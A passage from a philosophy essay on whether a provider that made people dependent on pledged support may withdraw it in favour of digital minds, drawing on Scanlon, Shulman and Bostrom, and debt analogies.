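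Most HIV patients had not given up another source of treatment either. Without American help, many would have died years ago, so they are more like the patient in Imperfect Drug than like the farmers. Their governments are more like the farmers, to the extent that they left laboratories and outreach workers to the Americans. A health ministry would therefore have a stronger complaint about induced dependence than most patients would, although the patients have far more to lose.

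### Can larger gains excuse stopping?

The provider in the hypothetical case wants to use its resources for digital minds, some of which may be super-beneficiaries. Suppose the energy that keeps one person's welfare at 40 instead of 5 would give a super-beneficiary G units of welfare. On a view that requires maximizing total welfare, the provider should stop feeding the person if G is more than 35, whatever it has pledged. The person's dependence matters on this view only because it makes the loss so large.

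Someone who holds this view might still hesitate to withdraw support because of the effect on the digital minds, which also depend on the provider. If it stops supporting people as soon as it finds a better use for the energy, the minds have reason to fear being replaced by a still more efficient kind of mind. This is a real reason not to withdraw support, but a large enough G would outweigh it.

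Others think that breaking a pledge, or abandoning people one has made dependent, is wrong even if the result would be somewhat better, but permissible when enough is at stake. If the good must be at least 100 times the harm, the provider may stop once G reaches 3,500, which a super-beneficiary might well gain. Any fixed threshold of this kind stops protecting people once somebody builds a mind efficient enough to cross it.

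One could avoid this result by arguing that the threshold applies only to disasters. Philosophers usually introduce it for cases such as a city that someone could save from destruction only by torturing a prisoner. It does not follow that a constraint also gives way to make beings who are already doing well even better off. The provider faces something like a disaster on both sides if digital minds will die without the energy, but not if they would only miss out on more intense pleasures.

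#### Many small gains and one large one

Scanlon rejects adding up small gains to justify a serious loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

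Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive could instead make each of a million digital minds very slightly happier. Those minds are like the viewers, and the provider cannot justify letting the person starve by adding up the minds' pleasures.

This does not help against a single super-beneficiary that stands to lose more than any human does. Suppose that without the energy the mind would lose 1,000 of its 10,000 units, while the person would lose 35 of their 40. One could reply that the mind would still have an excellent life at 9,000, and that it matters more to help those who are badly off. But to favour the person on these figures, one has to count each unit they lose as at least 29 of the mind's. Many people would accept that if the person would go hungry and the mind would only be slightly less happy. They would find it harder to accept if the mind needed the energy to survive,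 because it would then have as much at stake as the person.

If the minds do not exist yet and the provider has no moral reason to create them, it cannot excuse breaking its pledge by pointing to what they would gain.

#### What counts as a special justification?

Scanlon's Principle F allows someone to break an assurance if there is a special justification, but the principle's purpose limits what can count as one. People want a pledge of food because they fear that someone will one day have a better use for the energy needed to produce it. If the pledge lapsed whenever that happened, it would give them very little assurance. Finding that digital minds would gain more from the energy is therefore a poor justification, especially if the provider expected to build such minds when it made the pledge.

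An emergency that neither side had in mind is a better reason for supplying less. Suppose half the power stations fail, and the provider cannot keep all the people at 100 without letting existing digital minds die. Few people would insist that it keep its promise in full. Under Wonnell's distinction, the provider has an excuse for not supplying 100, but it should still try to keep people at 40, because they gave up their farms relying on an unconditional pledge. It can also owe them an explanation, and a return to 100 once the power stations are working again.

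The duty to keep people at 40 is harder to override, because someone who falls from 40 to 5 may die, and partly as a result of the provider having come, whereas someone who falls from 100 to 40 loses comforts that the provider's support gave them. If the provider had to choose between one person facing the fall to 5 and five digital minds, all of whom would die without its help, Hanna's judgement about the poisoned teapot suggests it should save the person. But the comparison is imperfect, and nobody has a convincing figure for how many minds would change the answer.

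### When human support is cheap

In a very rich AI economy, the conflict between people and digital minds might be far less even than it has looked so far. Suppose, purely for illustration, that keeping every human at 100 takes 0.1% of the economy's output, and that the economy grows by 10% a year. If the provider cuts everyone off, the digital minds' share rises from 99.9% to 100%. Growth would give them the same increase in output in about four days.

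Even if supporting ten billion humans takes only 0.1% of a huge economy's output, someone who wants the greatest total welfare would consider what else that output could do. If the other 99.9% runs 99.9 trillion minds, the 0.1% could run another 100 billion. Ending support would then look to that person like a good exchange, provided that the new minds were about as happy as the humans.

For everyone else, it matters a lot that the share is small. If the minds that already exist bear the cost equally, each gives up a thousandth of its resources, while a person who loses support may starve. This is like the World Cup case, except that each mind has even less at stake than each viewer did. The provider also couldn't cite its own needs as a special justification, because three years of rebuilding would barely affect its finances.

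Shulman and Bostrom argue for compromise with a similar comparison, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total welfare would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even a tiny share of such wealth would be enormous. A provider unsure which moral view is right should find this split attractive, since it gives up very little on one view to avoid a catastrophe on the other.

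The same figures would be much less comforting if support took a large share of output. Suppose keeping people at 100 takes 30% of output, and existing digital minds are short of energy. If the share is proportional to the welfare the support adds, keeping people at 40 would take about 11%. Once the farms were working, the provider would be giving up only the land and water they used. The argument for moving people from 100 to 40 is then strong, and it also supports starting to rebuild self-sufficiency early, while there is still enough for everyone.

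Low cost can also be a reason to suspect a provider's motives for ending support. The United States government cut foreign aid even though it typically spent about 1% of the federal budget on it. A provider may end cheap support because it has stopped caring about the recipients, rather than because it needs the resources.

### Must digital minds share the cost?

A digital mind that starts running 30 years after the farms closed never sold anyone bread or invited anyone to depend on it. It can fairly ask why it should get less energy because of what the provider did before it existed.

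If the provider owns the energy, it may never have been free to give new minds the part it owed to people. Someone who owes a friend $1,000 and is nearly bankrupt cannot escape the debt by giving all their money to a stranger. In many legal systems, the friend can recover the money from the stranger, even if the stranger knew nothing about the debt. The stranger did nothing wrong but received money that should have gone to the friend. In the same way, new minds have a claim only to the energy left after the provider has met its duty to people.

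The analogy fails once the minds are running, because a stranger who returns $1,000 is back where they started, while a mind that gives up its energy may die. Such a mind is like a second child born to a father who can barely feed the first. The second child is not responsible for the father's promises to the first, but depends on him just as completely. It would be wrong to let either child go hungry so that the other could have luxuries. If there is not enough for both, the father is to blame, and he cannot make things fair by choosing one. A provider can avoid this position by setting aside what it owes people before it creates any more minds.

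Minds may also have benefited from the closing of the farms. If a data centre stands on old farmland and cools its machines with irrigation water, the minds running there have gained from what the farmers lost. This gives them some reason to contribute even though they did not cause the loss, much as someone who inherits a stolen painting should return it. The reason does not apply to minds on the far side of the world that run on solar panels built by an economy that never fed anyone. Those minds have the same duty to help starving people as anyone else with energy to spare, but they do not share the provider's debt.

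The minds could argue that they can hardly have wronged anyone by existing, since they would not exist if the provider had met its obligations. That is true, but it also weakens their complaint about having to contribute. If their lives are well worth living even after they contribute, the provider has given them good lives that come with a burden, and at 0.1% of output most of them would not notice it.
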